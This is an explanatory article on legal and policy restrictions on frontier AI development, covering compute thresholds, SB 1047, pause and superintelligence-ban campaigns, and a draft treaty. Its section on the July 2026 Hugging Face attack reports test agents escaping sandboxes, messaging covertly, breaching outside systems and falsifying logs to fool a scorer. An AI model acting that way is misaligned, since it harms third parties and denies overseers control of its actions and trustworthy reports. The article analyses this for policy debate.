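# Non-military restrictions on AI development and their comparative harms

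## What are non-military restrictions on AI?

Non-military restrictions on artificial intelligence are rules, agreements and orders that limit how people develop or use AI without using armed force or sabotage. Examples include a legal cap on the computing power of a training run, a licence that a company must hold before it releases a model, an export control on chips, a six-month pause and an outright ban. Some already exist. The United States, for instance, has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to certain countries. Campaigners, legislators and some AI companies have proposed many more, mostly for *frontier models*, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. The best-known proposal of 2023 was a voluntary six-month halt, and by 2026 members of the US Congress had drafted a permanent ban with prison terms. Much of the dispute is about how much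 harm a restriction prevents, how much it causes, and whether another measure would do better on both counts.

### How developers make and use a frontier model

An AI model of this kind consists of a very large set of numbers, called *weights*, and the software that runs them. The weights determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. *Training* sets the weights. A computer feeds the model an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the gap, and repeats this across an enormous body of text. This first stage is usually the largest. Later training, or *fine-tuning*, adjusts the weights again, either on smaller, selected data or by rewarding good answers. It turns a system that only continues text into one that follows instructions, writes programs or operates other software. *Inference*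 means running the finished model, which takes some computation for every answer but doesn't change the weights.

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications. FLOP per second, by contrast, measures a chip's speed. Legal thresholds tend to sit at 10^25 or 10^26 operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second would need about 3,000 years to reach 10^26. A 2024 California bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (AGORA, 2024), defined a "computing cluster" as machines able in theory to perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, the same run would take under twelve days. Few organisations own such machines, which is a large part of why regulators find compute attractive to control.

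Regulators can also know how much computation went into training a model before anyone has tested it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, argued in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that most researchers accepted total training computation as a good proxy for a model's power. But the proxy can miss changes made after initial training. SB 1047 listed several ways to change what a model can do at that stage: fine-tuning it, giving it tools or data, removing its safeguards, or combining it with other software. Most of these add little or nothing to the operation count.

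A rule's reach also depends on whether a model's weights are published and whether the rule covers development, deployment or both. When a developer publishes the weights (an *open-weight* release), anyone with suitable hardware can run, copy and alter the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but only of models and derivatives under their own control. *Development* means building and training a model, and *deployment* means putting it to use. A company can deploy a powerful model internally for months before outsiders see it, although people often equate deployment with public release.

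*Recursive self-improvement* is the use of AI systems to build more capable successors, which can then help to build their own. Developers do this work internally, so a rule that applies only to public release would not cover it. If each generation shortens the wait for the next, a regulator who examines models at release may always be looking at an old one.

*Superintelligence* is AI that exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks. There is no agreed test for it, and definitions vary even within one campaign. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* describes systems that would significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the campaign's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses "most" instead. The difference hardly matters in a petition, but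 it could decide a case under a criminal statute, because a system might outperform every human at mathematics, programming and persuasion and still fail at many other tasks.

### What the measures restrict

A restriction can take hold at any point between the chip factory and the user.

| Object of the rule | What the rule limits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Who may buy or build the hardware | Export controls on advanced AI chips |
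| Training runs | Whether a run may start, and how large it may be | A proposed treaty on training compute |
| Research | Which lines of work people may pursue | A prohibition on work towards superintelligence |
| Capabilities | What a system may be able to do, however its makers trained it | A bar on systems that replicate autonomously |
| Release | Whether a finished model may reach others | SB 1047's bar on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk |
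| Users and uses | Who may use a model, and for what | A bar on giving AI authority over nuclear launches |

Hardware is physical and scarce, so inspectors can find and count it. But a rule on hardware restricts a cancer researcher's training run as much as a reckless one. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* mentions a moratorium on new AI data centres that Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and other lawmakers proposed in 2026. The moratorium would hold back computing capacity regardless of how its owners meant to use it. Rules on use can be far more precise, but they apply only once the dangerous model exists, and someone may steal it or ignore the rule.

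Measures also differ in form. A *compute cap* legally limits the operations or hardware used in one training run. *Licensing* forbids an activity unless an authority has approved it in advance. A *waiting period* bars a new model from a stated use for a fixed time, after which no further approval is needed. A *pause* halts a class of development until a set date or until a condition is met, while a *ban* has no built-in end.

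Real proposals do not always match their labels. The Future of Life Institute's superintelligence statement calls for a "prohibition", but its signatories would lift it once there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed it, said in Hardin's release that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Its form is that of a conditional pause with no end date, which would last forever if the conditions were never met. According to TechRadar, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has described something closer to a movable cap, with limits on intelligence that rise as safety techniques improve.

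Restrictions also differ in who imposes them. A company can restrict itself, but it can drop the restriction just as easily. A state can bind the firms within its jurisdiction. According to Governor Gavin Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A national government can cover more companies, and governments acting together by treaty can cover more still, provided that rivals can agree. Any measure with limited reach is subject to *leakage*, in which the restricted work moves to places or actors outside the rule. The US federal government has so far declined to use one of the main tools, mandatory licensing before new models are released. Executive Order 14409 rules it out but provides for some measures on national security, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

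### Disclosure, prohibition and force

Many AI laws require developers to publish safety plans, run tests, hire auditors or report accidents, but let them carry on whatever the results. California lawmakers moved in this direction after SB 1047. Amendments to a later frontier-AI bill, summarised in an analysis for the California State Assembly, recast the required safety protocols as "frontier AI frameworks" for large developers only, simplified the disclosure duties, and gave developers making less than $500 million a lighter transparency report. Any effect such rules have comes through embarrassment, lawsuits and better-informed officials. A testing rule becomes a restriction when failure has a consequence, such as a ban on releasing the model.

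Air strikes on data centres and covert attacks on a rival's AI project, which some strategists have proposed as a deterrent, can also halt development. Non-military restrictions can still be severe, since a ban may send people to prison for decades. They differ from military action because the people subject to a law can read it beforehand, comply with it and contest it in court, and because enforcing it does not require destroying buildings.

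### From a pause letter to draft bills

The first such proposal to reach a wide public was the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published that March, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for a public, verifiable pause by every key actor, and for a government moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. More than 1,100 people had signed when Fortune (2023) reported the letter, among them Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. By early May there were 27,565 signatures.

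In its answers to critics, the Future of Life Institute stressed that the pause it requested was narrow and would allow other AI research and the use of products already on the market to continue. It cited as a precedent the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had halted certain experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them. The institute argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, but it also conceded that the reforms it wanted would take longer than that. A pause long enough to build new regulators would have needed a better answer to concerns about foreign rivals. The laboratories did not pause and went on to train larger models.

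California came closer to binding law. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. By the text in AGORA, it covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and models that someone made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. Before training began, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build the capacity for a full shutdown and write a safety and security protocol. Before release, or before any use beyond training and evaluation, it had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm". The definition covered:

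- mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- the same scale of harm from a model acting with little human oversight, in ways that would be serious crimes if a person did them;
- other harms of comparable gravity.

If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the developer could not release the model or put it to ordinary use. No official had to approve a model in advance, so SB 1047 was not a licensing law. The developer judged the risk itself, but had to commission an outside audit each year from 2026 and send the Attorney General a signed statement of compliance.

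Both houses of the legislature passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a threshold based on cost and computation could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones or more so. That argument supports covering more models at least as much as it supports covering none. He also objected that the bill applied the same strict standards to a large model's most basic functions as to critical decisions or sensitive data. He preferred to regulate uses instead of models, with rules that took account of where a system was deployed. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

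The campaigns became international in 2025. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), led by Niki Iliadis of The Future Society and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the French Center for AI Safety, appeared in September during the United Nations General Assembly. It urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on prohibitions with robust enforcement. The suggested red lines cover uses of AI, such as mass surveillance or control over nuclear weapons, and capabilities, such as an AI agent's ability to disrupt critical infrastructure through cyberattacks. The organisers endorsed no particular line, which made the call easier to sign but left diplomats the harder task of choosing the prohibitions. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Within days, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, told the UN Security Council that the United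 States rejected centralised global governance of AI.

The superintelligence statement came a month later, on 22 October, going by the date of Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Its backers ranged from Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, to the political strategist Steve Bannon. The Future of Life Institute has counted 71,390 signatures. In a poll of Americans that the institute published alongside the statement, 64% said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, claimed in Hardin's release that 95% did not want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have reached that figure by subtracting the 5% who favoured unregulated development, but whether people favour unregulated development is a different question. The 64% is the better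 guide, though a campaigning organisation ran the poll.

In September 2026, Alex Sobel, a British member of parliament, introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Bill, and Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Sanders intends to revive the American bill when the new Congress convenes in January, according to TechRadar.

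### Who stands to lose

Restrictions can harm developers, who may lose revenue, abandon projects or face penalties, and small firms may struggle with the paperwork alone. They can harm users, who wait longer for a useful tool or never get it. They can harm third parties too, such as a patient whose treatment depended on research that slowed down, or people exposed to a less careful developer abroad who took over the work. The absence of a restriction can also harm people, many of whom never used the product, such as those in a hospital whose systems fail in an AI-assisted cyberattack, or those infected by an engineered pathogen. Developers can suffer as well, since an accident at one company can reduce public trust in all of them. No one knows the size of these losses in advance. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and quoted by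 analysts for the California State Assembly, warns that early measures based on thin evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, while waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared, or make mitigation impossible if capabilities advance suddenly.

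## What would justify a restriction?

A company that trains a more capable model keeps the revenue if things go well. If the model helps someone attack a hospital, or attacks one unprompted, much of the loss falls on people who never bought the product or agreed to the risk. Economists call such a cost to outsiders an *externality*. A developer that doesn't have to pay for it has too little reason to avoid it, and may take risks that the people exposed to them would refuse. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*. The usual remedy for an externality is to make the developer pay compensation, which works for a stolen database. It doesn't work if the loss exceeds the company's assets or the disaster leaves nobody alive to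 sue, and those cases favour stopping an activity in advance over charging for it afterwards.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An *agent* is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 problems in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards to find out what they could do. It ran them in *sandboxes*, which are isolated virtual computers that should have had no open route to the internet.

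The trouble began in training, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 12 May an agent left a note for others on an internal server from which models could install software. By the end of the month, agents had also made that server send requests to the internet on their behalf. The server crashed in early July. OpenAI's staff rebuilt it, which also erased the agents' message board, and restarted the tests. By 8 July, agents stuck on their problems had a new board, where they wrote messages in directory names. They found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed online and combined them with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software. By 12 July they had administrator-level or similar access to several of the company's computer clusters.

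Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they counted about 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages on the message board, and found that about 700 agents joined the attack. The agents could already produce the hidden answers without solving the problems. They attacked mainly to learn how to fool the automatic scorer, because they expected it to check their method as well as their answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check the method, so the break-in could not have raised their marks.

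OpenAI didn't notice the intrusion for a week. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July. One of its teams had seen the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how much the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that the company failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments.

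Hugging Face had no say in the test and was harmed by it, so the test had a real externality. The model that led the attack was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a rule on public release would not have covered it. Other companies' agents have also hacked outside organisations. The Nation counts four such hacks by Anthropic's agents and one by Meta's. OpenAI later confirmed that its agents had also hit RubyGems, a widely used store of program code. Researchers said the agents uploaded some 2,000 malicious packages there, but OpenAI called those actions benign.

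Experts disagree about what this implies for catastrophic risk. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote that compared with earlier hacks the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", as quoted in The Nation. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, said in an interview with Mounk, *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, that extinction by AI is about as likely as aliens landing tomorrow. Both statements are impressions. The record is good evidence that a leading developer can lose track of hundreds of cooperating agents, and that such agents will attack strangers for a test score. It is much weaker evidence that agents could keep control of computers and money while people were trying to stop them. OpenAI began to shut down the test runs on the day its monitors raised the alarm. The agents took limited private data and got in one another's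 way. A Hugging Face employee quoted by Fortune (2026) said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

Several details of the incident are reasons not to be complacent. After the raid on Hugging Face, the agents attacked OpenAI's own network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. They also put a lot of work into falsifying the logs of their actions. They did this to fool a scorer, but people read logs to investigate such incidents. OpenAI also asked the outside investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July.

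### Acting before the evidence is in

OpenAI did not intend to train agents to conspire, and believes the habit grew out of training in which it let them work together legitimately. Staff later reviewed the records and found that severe unauthorised communication had become more frequent over the course of one training run. If dangerous abilities and habits can emerge during training, and the first clear sign of them is what a trained model does, then a regulator who waits for proof will always act after the model exists. On this argument, some rules have to apply before or during training.

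Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw the opposite conclusion from the same premise in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They argue that precautionary rules suit AI badly because its risks are so hard to identify before deployment. Their argument has some force, because a regulator who can't predict which training run will turn out dangerous can't tell which one to stop, and will stop many harmless ones.

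The case for acting early therefore depends heavily on irreversibility. When people can repair a mistake, as OpenAI did by rebuilding its servers, letting it happen and learning from it often does less harm than preventing it. Nobody can undo an extinction or recall published model weights. If one possible error is permanent and the other is only a delay, delaying development leaves people free to choose either path later. But delay can also cause permanent losses, as when a patient dies before a treatment arrives, and a new power to forbid research may prove hard to repeal. Irreversibility therefore favours restriction only where the permanent loss it might prevent is plainly larger than the permanent losses it would cause.

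### Why developers may not slow down alone

Even a developer that accepts all this may carry on because it fears that a rival will overtake it. Suppose two developers each rate the outcome 3 if both slow down, 1 if both race, 4 if they race while the other slows, and 0 if they slow while the other races. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, getting 4 instead of 3 if the other slows and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. So both race and end up with 1, although both could have had 3. An enforceable rule that requires both to slow down would make each better off.

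The numbers are invented, and the result depends on their order. A developer that feared catastrophe enough to rate a joint race below 0 would do better to slow down alone. One that saw almost no danger would not want the rule at all. The argument fits companies that are worried but not desperate, which is roughly how Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI sounded in September 2026, when all three called for slower development. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* notes that this unusual agreement among rivals invited some scepticism about their motives. Competition doesn't rule out every unilateral step, since OpenAI delayed its largest training runs after the July attack without being legally required to. A rule that binds only one of the two developers leaves that developer with 0, so the argument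 supports restrictions only if they cover the main competitors, including those abroad.

### What a restriction takes from legitimate users

The same model that plans a burglary of a computer network can help the network's owner to find the weak spots. Nearly every measure that stops bad uses of AI also hinders good ones, which Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, call the *Misuse-Use Tradeoff*. By misuse they mean intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes, so an accident such as the July attack falls outside their scheme. They propose that decision-makers estimate two ratios and multiply them:

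*Value ratio* = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

*Targetedness ratio* = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of legitimate uses caught) × (average effect on misuses ÷ average effect on uses)

The product is the harm prevented divided by the benefit lost. Above 1, the measure does more good than harm, leaving aside the cost of running it. (In one passage the paper defines targetedness the other way up, but the formula only makes sense as given here.)

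Suppose a model has a million legitimate uses worth $10 each and a thousand misuses that do $5,000 of damage each. The value ratio is $5 million over $10 million, or 0.5. When the paper appeared, OpenAI had recently produced a detector that caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of other text. If a filter on the model were no more accurate than that, and every flagged use were lost entirely, it would prevent $1.3 million of harm and destroy $0.9 million of value, for a score of about 1.4. A blunt ban stops good and bad uses alike, so its targetedness is 1 and it scores only 0.5.

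A small chance of disaster can outweigh these figures. If we add a 1% chance of a misuse that costs $10 billion, the blunt ban scores 10.5, but if the chance is 0.01%, the score falls to 0.6. Much of the disagreement about AI restrictions is over probabilities like this one, which nobody has been able to measure.

Anderljung and Hazell therefore add more practical criteria. They argue that limiting a capability is more likely to be warranted when measures at a later stage are not enough, the possible harm is large, and the limit can be targeted. Later measures include blocking the damage once someone has misused a model and punishing the culprit. Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer these measures because a police officer investigating a fraud knows far more about the context than a developer trying to predict what a user might do.

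One of their cases is a drug-discovery program called MegaSyn, which normally penalises molecules that it predicts to be toxic. In 2021 two researchers reversed that setting, in effect by swapping a 1 and a 0. They ran the program for a few hours on a 2015 MacBook, and it listed more than 40,000 toxins, some with a higher predicted lethality than the nerve agent VX. The possible harm is large, and measures taken after an attack would be weak, since a poisoner can strike almost anywhere and punishment comes too late for the victims. A targeted limit is also available, because the owner of such a program could offer it only through an online service that withholds highly toxic results from everyone but approved researchers and keeps a record of requests.

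The case for that limit is good but incomplete. The researchers built MegaSyn from public data and software, so a determined chemist could build another. Anderljung and Hazell accept this, and suggest that checks on companies that synthesise chemicals to order probably matter more. A cap on training compute would not help, because the program ran on an old laptop. By their criteria, the case for restricting automated *spear phishing*, in which a fraudster sends a message tailored to one victim, is weaker. A fraudulent message can look just like a marketing email, so any filter strict enough to stop the fraud would also block many legitimate messages.

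### The proportionality test

Courts in Europe, Canada and elsewhere ask related questions when a government limits a right. Under a *proportionality test*, the government must pursue a legitimate aim. The measure must be *suitable*, meaning it would help achieve that aim, and *necessary*, meaning no gentler measure would work as well. Its benefit must also outweigh the burden on the people restricted.

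Suppose a government cited the attack on Hugging Face to justify a law halting the training of more capable models for six months. Protecting outsiders from rogue agents is a legitimate aim. The halt would be partly suitable, because the agents' illicit messaging emerged and grew during training. But it would not restrict existing models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released after the model's agents took part in the attack.

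The law runs into difficulty on necessity, because a rule that required properly isolated test machines and live monitoring would burden developers far less. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (AI as Normal Technology, September 2026) that known methods of control would have prevented the incident. If the aim is to prevent a repeat of July, the halt therefore fails the necessity test. But they also warn that agents will outgrow today's controls unless companies and governments invest in better ones. A containment rule might then work less well than a halt if the aim is to keep control of models that don't exist yet, and a judge would have to decide how far to trust a forecast. The final balancing would be hard too, because losing six months of progress improves safety only if somebody uses the time to improve the controls.

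### A duty to regulate?

A proportionality test determines what a government may do. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, three law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that international law also obliges states to act. They start from the claim that AI has a nonzero but unknown chance of causing human extinction. They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

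Next they invoke the *precautionary principle*, familiar from environmental law. Under this principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventing harm that may be serious and irreversible. They argue that it has become a general principle of international law and now covers threats to humanity's existence. Their last step draws on human-rights law, where the right to life forbids states to kill arbitrarily and requires them to protect people from threats to life, including those from private companies. They conclude that the duty to protect, read together with the precautionary principle, extends to regulating AI before anyone has proved the danger. They add that existing laws, including the European Union's AI Act, do not directly address extinction.

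Each step is open to challenge. The professors concede that the legal limits of the precautionary principle are still debated. If restrictions could also cause deaths, precaution counts against them as well. Even if a court accepted the whole argument, it would establish only a duty to do something about the risk, which a state might meet with audits and safety standards. The argument is most useful against governments that treat doing nothing as neutral, and it gives little help in choosing between a licence and a ban.

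### The presumption of liberty

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that whoever wants a restriction has to justify it to the people it binds. In their view, a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they put many forecasts of AI catastrophe in that category.

Montana has turned a presumption of this sort into law. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires government actions that restrict the private ownership or use of computational resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The act defines such an interest as one of the highest order in protecting the public that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means. Its examples include preventing fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes and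 abating nuisances from data centres. "Computational resources" covers practically anything that processes information, from chips to algorithms. The James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America*, which argues for such laws, calls Montana the first jurisdiction in the world to enact a right to compute.

A Montana county that capped the size of training runs would struggle to show that the cap was "demonstrably" necessary. Preventing mass deaths is surely an interest of the highest order, but the evidence about catastrophe consists largely of forecasts. The act binds only state and local government and does not affect federal law, so it could not block a ban passed by Congress. It protects only "lawful purposes", and if a later state law made certain training runs illegal, a court would have to decide whether the protection still applied. The act also addresses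 some risks from AI by requiring a risk-management policy from anyone who lets an AI system control critical infrastructure.

Supporters of restrictions reply that the people exposed to a risk also have rights. The Montana act is based on rights to property and free expression, and Hugging Face's servers were also property. A presumption that protects only those who want to run the computation favours them over the people put at risk. Reasonable people can also disagree that the danger is negligible.

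### Normal technology and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor's defence of liberty rests on their view of AI as a *normal technology*, which spreads through society only as fast as institutions can adopt it, however fast the inventions arrive. They call a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals a *speculative risk*, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the matter. The asteroid YR4 posed a risk of this kind early in 2025, when astronomers gave it a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the usual calculation, in which a 10% chance of an outcome with value U counts as 0.1 × U. Insurers can price car accidents because there have been many of them. AI catastrophe has no comparable record and no precise model, and individual estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

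*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, favours government investment in *resilience*, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, over *nonproliferation*, which tries to keep powerful AI in few hands. Nuclear controls could work because bombs need enriched uranium. AI has no such bottleneck, and by the essay's estimate openly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. To maintain nonproliferation, governments would need ever stricter measures, such as licences for each release and limits on open weights. The United States once tried to restrict encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

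Resilience has a decent record in computer security. For years, anyone could download automated tools that found software flaws at superhuman scale, but defenders made better use of these tools than attackers because defenders had fuller access to their own systems. The equivalent for biological weapons would be screening orders for synthetic DNA, which helps whether or not the attacker used AI.

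The July attack damaged one part of this position. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor argued that organisations would give AI systems power over important matters only after the systems had proved reliable in lesser ones. They said that a robot that broke traffic laws to fetch paperclips faster would be shut down immediately and redesigned. OpenAI's agents took access that nobody had given them, and they were shut down more than a week after they broke into Hugging Face. The 2025 essay also mentioned a boat-racing program that had learned to circle for points instead of finishing the race, and predicted that agents trained that way would be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. OpenAI's account of the attack cites what appears to be the same program as an early case of the cheating that led its agents to Hugging Face.

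The two have since changed their position somewhat. In their September essay, they concede that controlling agents remains an unsolved problem. They call for developers to be liable for what their agents do, and for corporate governance standards as a way to pace frontier development. They still oppose nonproliferation as the main defence because, they argue, a single breakthrough in cheap training could suddenly defeat it.

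Resilience also has gaps. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has invested little in it, and that schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended. Some measures they favour, such as open model releases, would make a superintelligence harder to control if one appeared. And since no society can recover from extinction, resilience protects against it only if it can prevent it. Derek Thompson, a writer whose essay prompted their 2026 reply, shares their view of the job market but thinks that dangers unknown even to AI's developers justify extraordinary rules on what companies may release.

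The two camps come closest to agreeing on measures that gain a little time. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release, done well, could give defenders longer to prepare. A delay of a few months while hospitals patch their systems can be justified without agreement on the probability of extinction, but a permanent ban almost certainly can't.

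## How would limits on training compute and capability work?

If some models are too dangerous to build, the most direct rule would be a *capability limit*, which forbids models that can do dangerous things. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives autonomous replication as an example of an ability that might trigger such a limit. A developer would test whether a model could copy itself to other computers and keep running there, and would halt development if it could. The rule would apply only to dangerous models, whatever their size, which would address Governor Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 overlooked small models.

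Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before its developer trains it. By the time a test finds a dangerous ability, the weights already exist and someone can copy them. A test can also miss the ability, since a model that tries to fool a scorer, as OpenAI's agents did in July, may not show everything it can do.

Regulators can estimate how much compute a training run will use before it starts, from the number of chips and how long they will run. For this reason, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose limiting compute in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, although they would rather limit capability. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose researchers want governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Article IV of their November 2025 draft treaty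 sets the thresholds.

### The draft agreement's thresholds

The United States and China would lead the agreement, and they would press other countries to join. It sets three limits on the operations in a training run:

- **10^24 FLOP (the "Strict Threshold").** Nobody may train a new model with more than this.
- **10^23 FLOP (the "Strict Post-training Threshold").** Nobody may use more than this to modify a model after its initial training. All further training of models that predate the agreement falls under this limit.
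- **10^22 FLOP (the "Monitored Threshold").** Runs above this need approval in advance. Runs below it need no approval and face no monitoring.

A developer who wanted to train a model using between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would have to submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the operation count. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would both have to approve the run in writing, and it could use only techniques on an official whitelist. The agreement's international staff, the Coalition Technical Body, could examine partly trained versions and order a pause if they found worrying abilities. They could also test finished models and use the results to revise the thresholds. The draft agreement therefore includes a kind of capability limit, but only for models below the compute cap.

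The cap is low. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10^24. Scher and colleagues wanted a margin for better training methods, because nobody knows at what scale the danger begins. They describe their numbers as guesses that need more study. They cite the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, as a precedent. However, operations are only a rough measure of a model's power, unlike yield, which directly measures a bomb's destructive power.

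Under this cap, a company could not train a new general-purpose model at the scale of 2025's leading ones, even if it meant to use the model only to translate contracts. Scher and colleagues would let the technical body grant exceptions, including some above 10^24, for work such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations. But either the United States or China could veto an exception, so a German company with a promising medical model would need both governments to allow it. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan gives up useful AI and imposes costs on industry and financial markets. They think even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify these losses, but a reader who puts the chance at one in a million would have no reason to agree.

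### What a fixed cap stops, and for how long

Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40% of the rated speed of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. Ten such chips perform 4 × 10^15 operations per second, so they would finish a training run of 10^22 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A run a hundred times larger would take the same time on a hundred times as many chips.

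The calculation has to cover more than chips, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer operations. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a system that needs 10^25 operations today (the trigger in Sanders and Casar's bill) would need only 10^24 in about 2.1 years.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Chips needed for a 29-day run | Rule for a new model in the draft agreement | When a system that needs 10^25 today would fit |
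|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 10 | No approval needed up to this point | 6.3 years |
| 10^23 | 100 | Approval needed | 4.2 years |
| 10^24 | 1,000 | Approval needed up to this point, ban above it | 2.1 years |
| 10^25 | 10,000 | Ban | Today |

A fixed cap therefore stops less each year. After 2.1 years, a developer who had obeyed the cap could apply to train a system that it once excluded. After 6.3 years, anyone with ten chips could train that system in a month without telling anyone. To keep it out of reach, the technical body would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year, from 10^24 to about 3.7 × 10^22 after three years. Each cut would restrict smaller companies and university groups that had never come near the original limit, so the harm to legitimate users would grow as the cap fell.

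The threefold rate may be too low. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At sixtyfold, a system that now needs 10^25 operations would fall under a 10^24 limit in less than seven months, possibly before negotiators had agreed on the first adjustment.

### Finding the chips

A cap on operations would have little effect if people could perform them in secret, so Article V would require every group of connected chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to sit in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. By the paper's figures, they could reach 10^22 operations in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. Those figures assume a coarser number format, which makes each chip about two and a half times as fast as the one in the example above. At the example's speed, the larger run would take about five years. The owner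 of 16 undeclared chips could therefore break the lower threshold within weeks but would need years to break the upper one.

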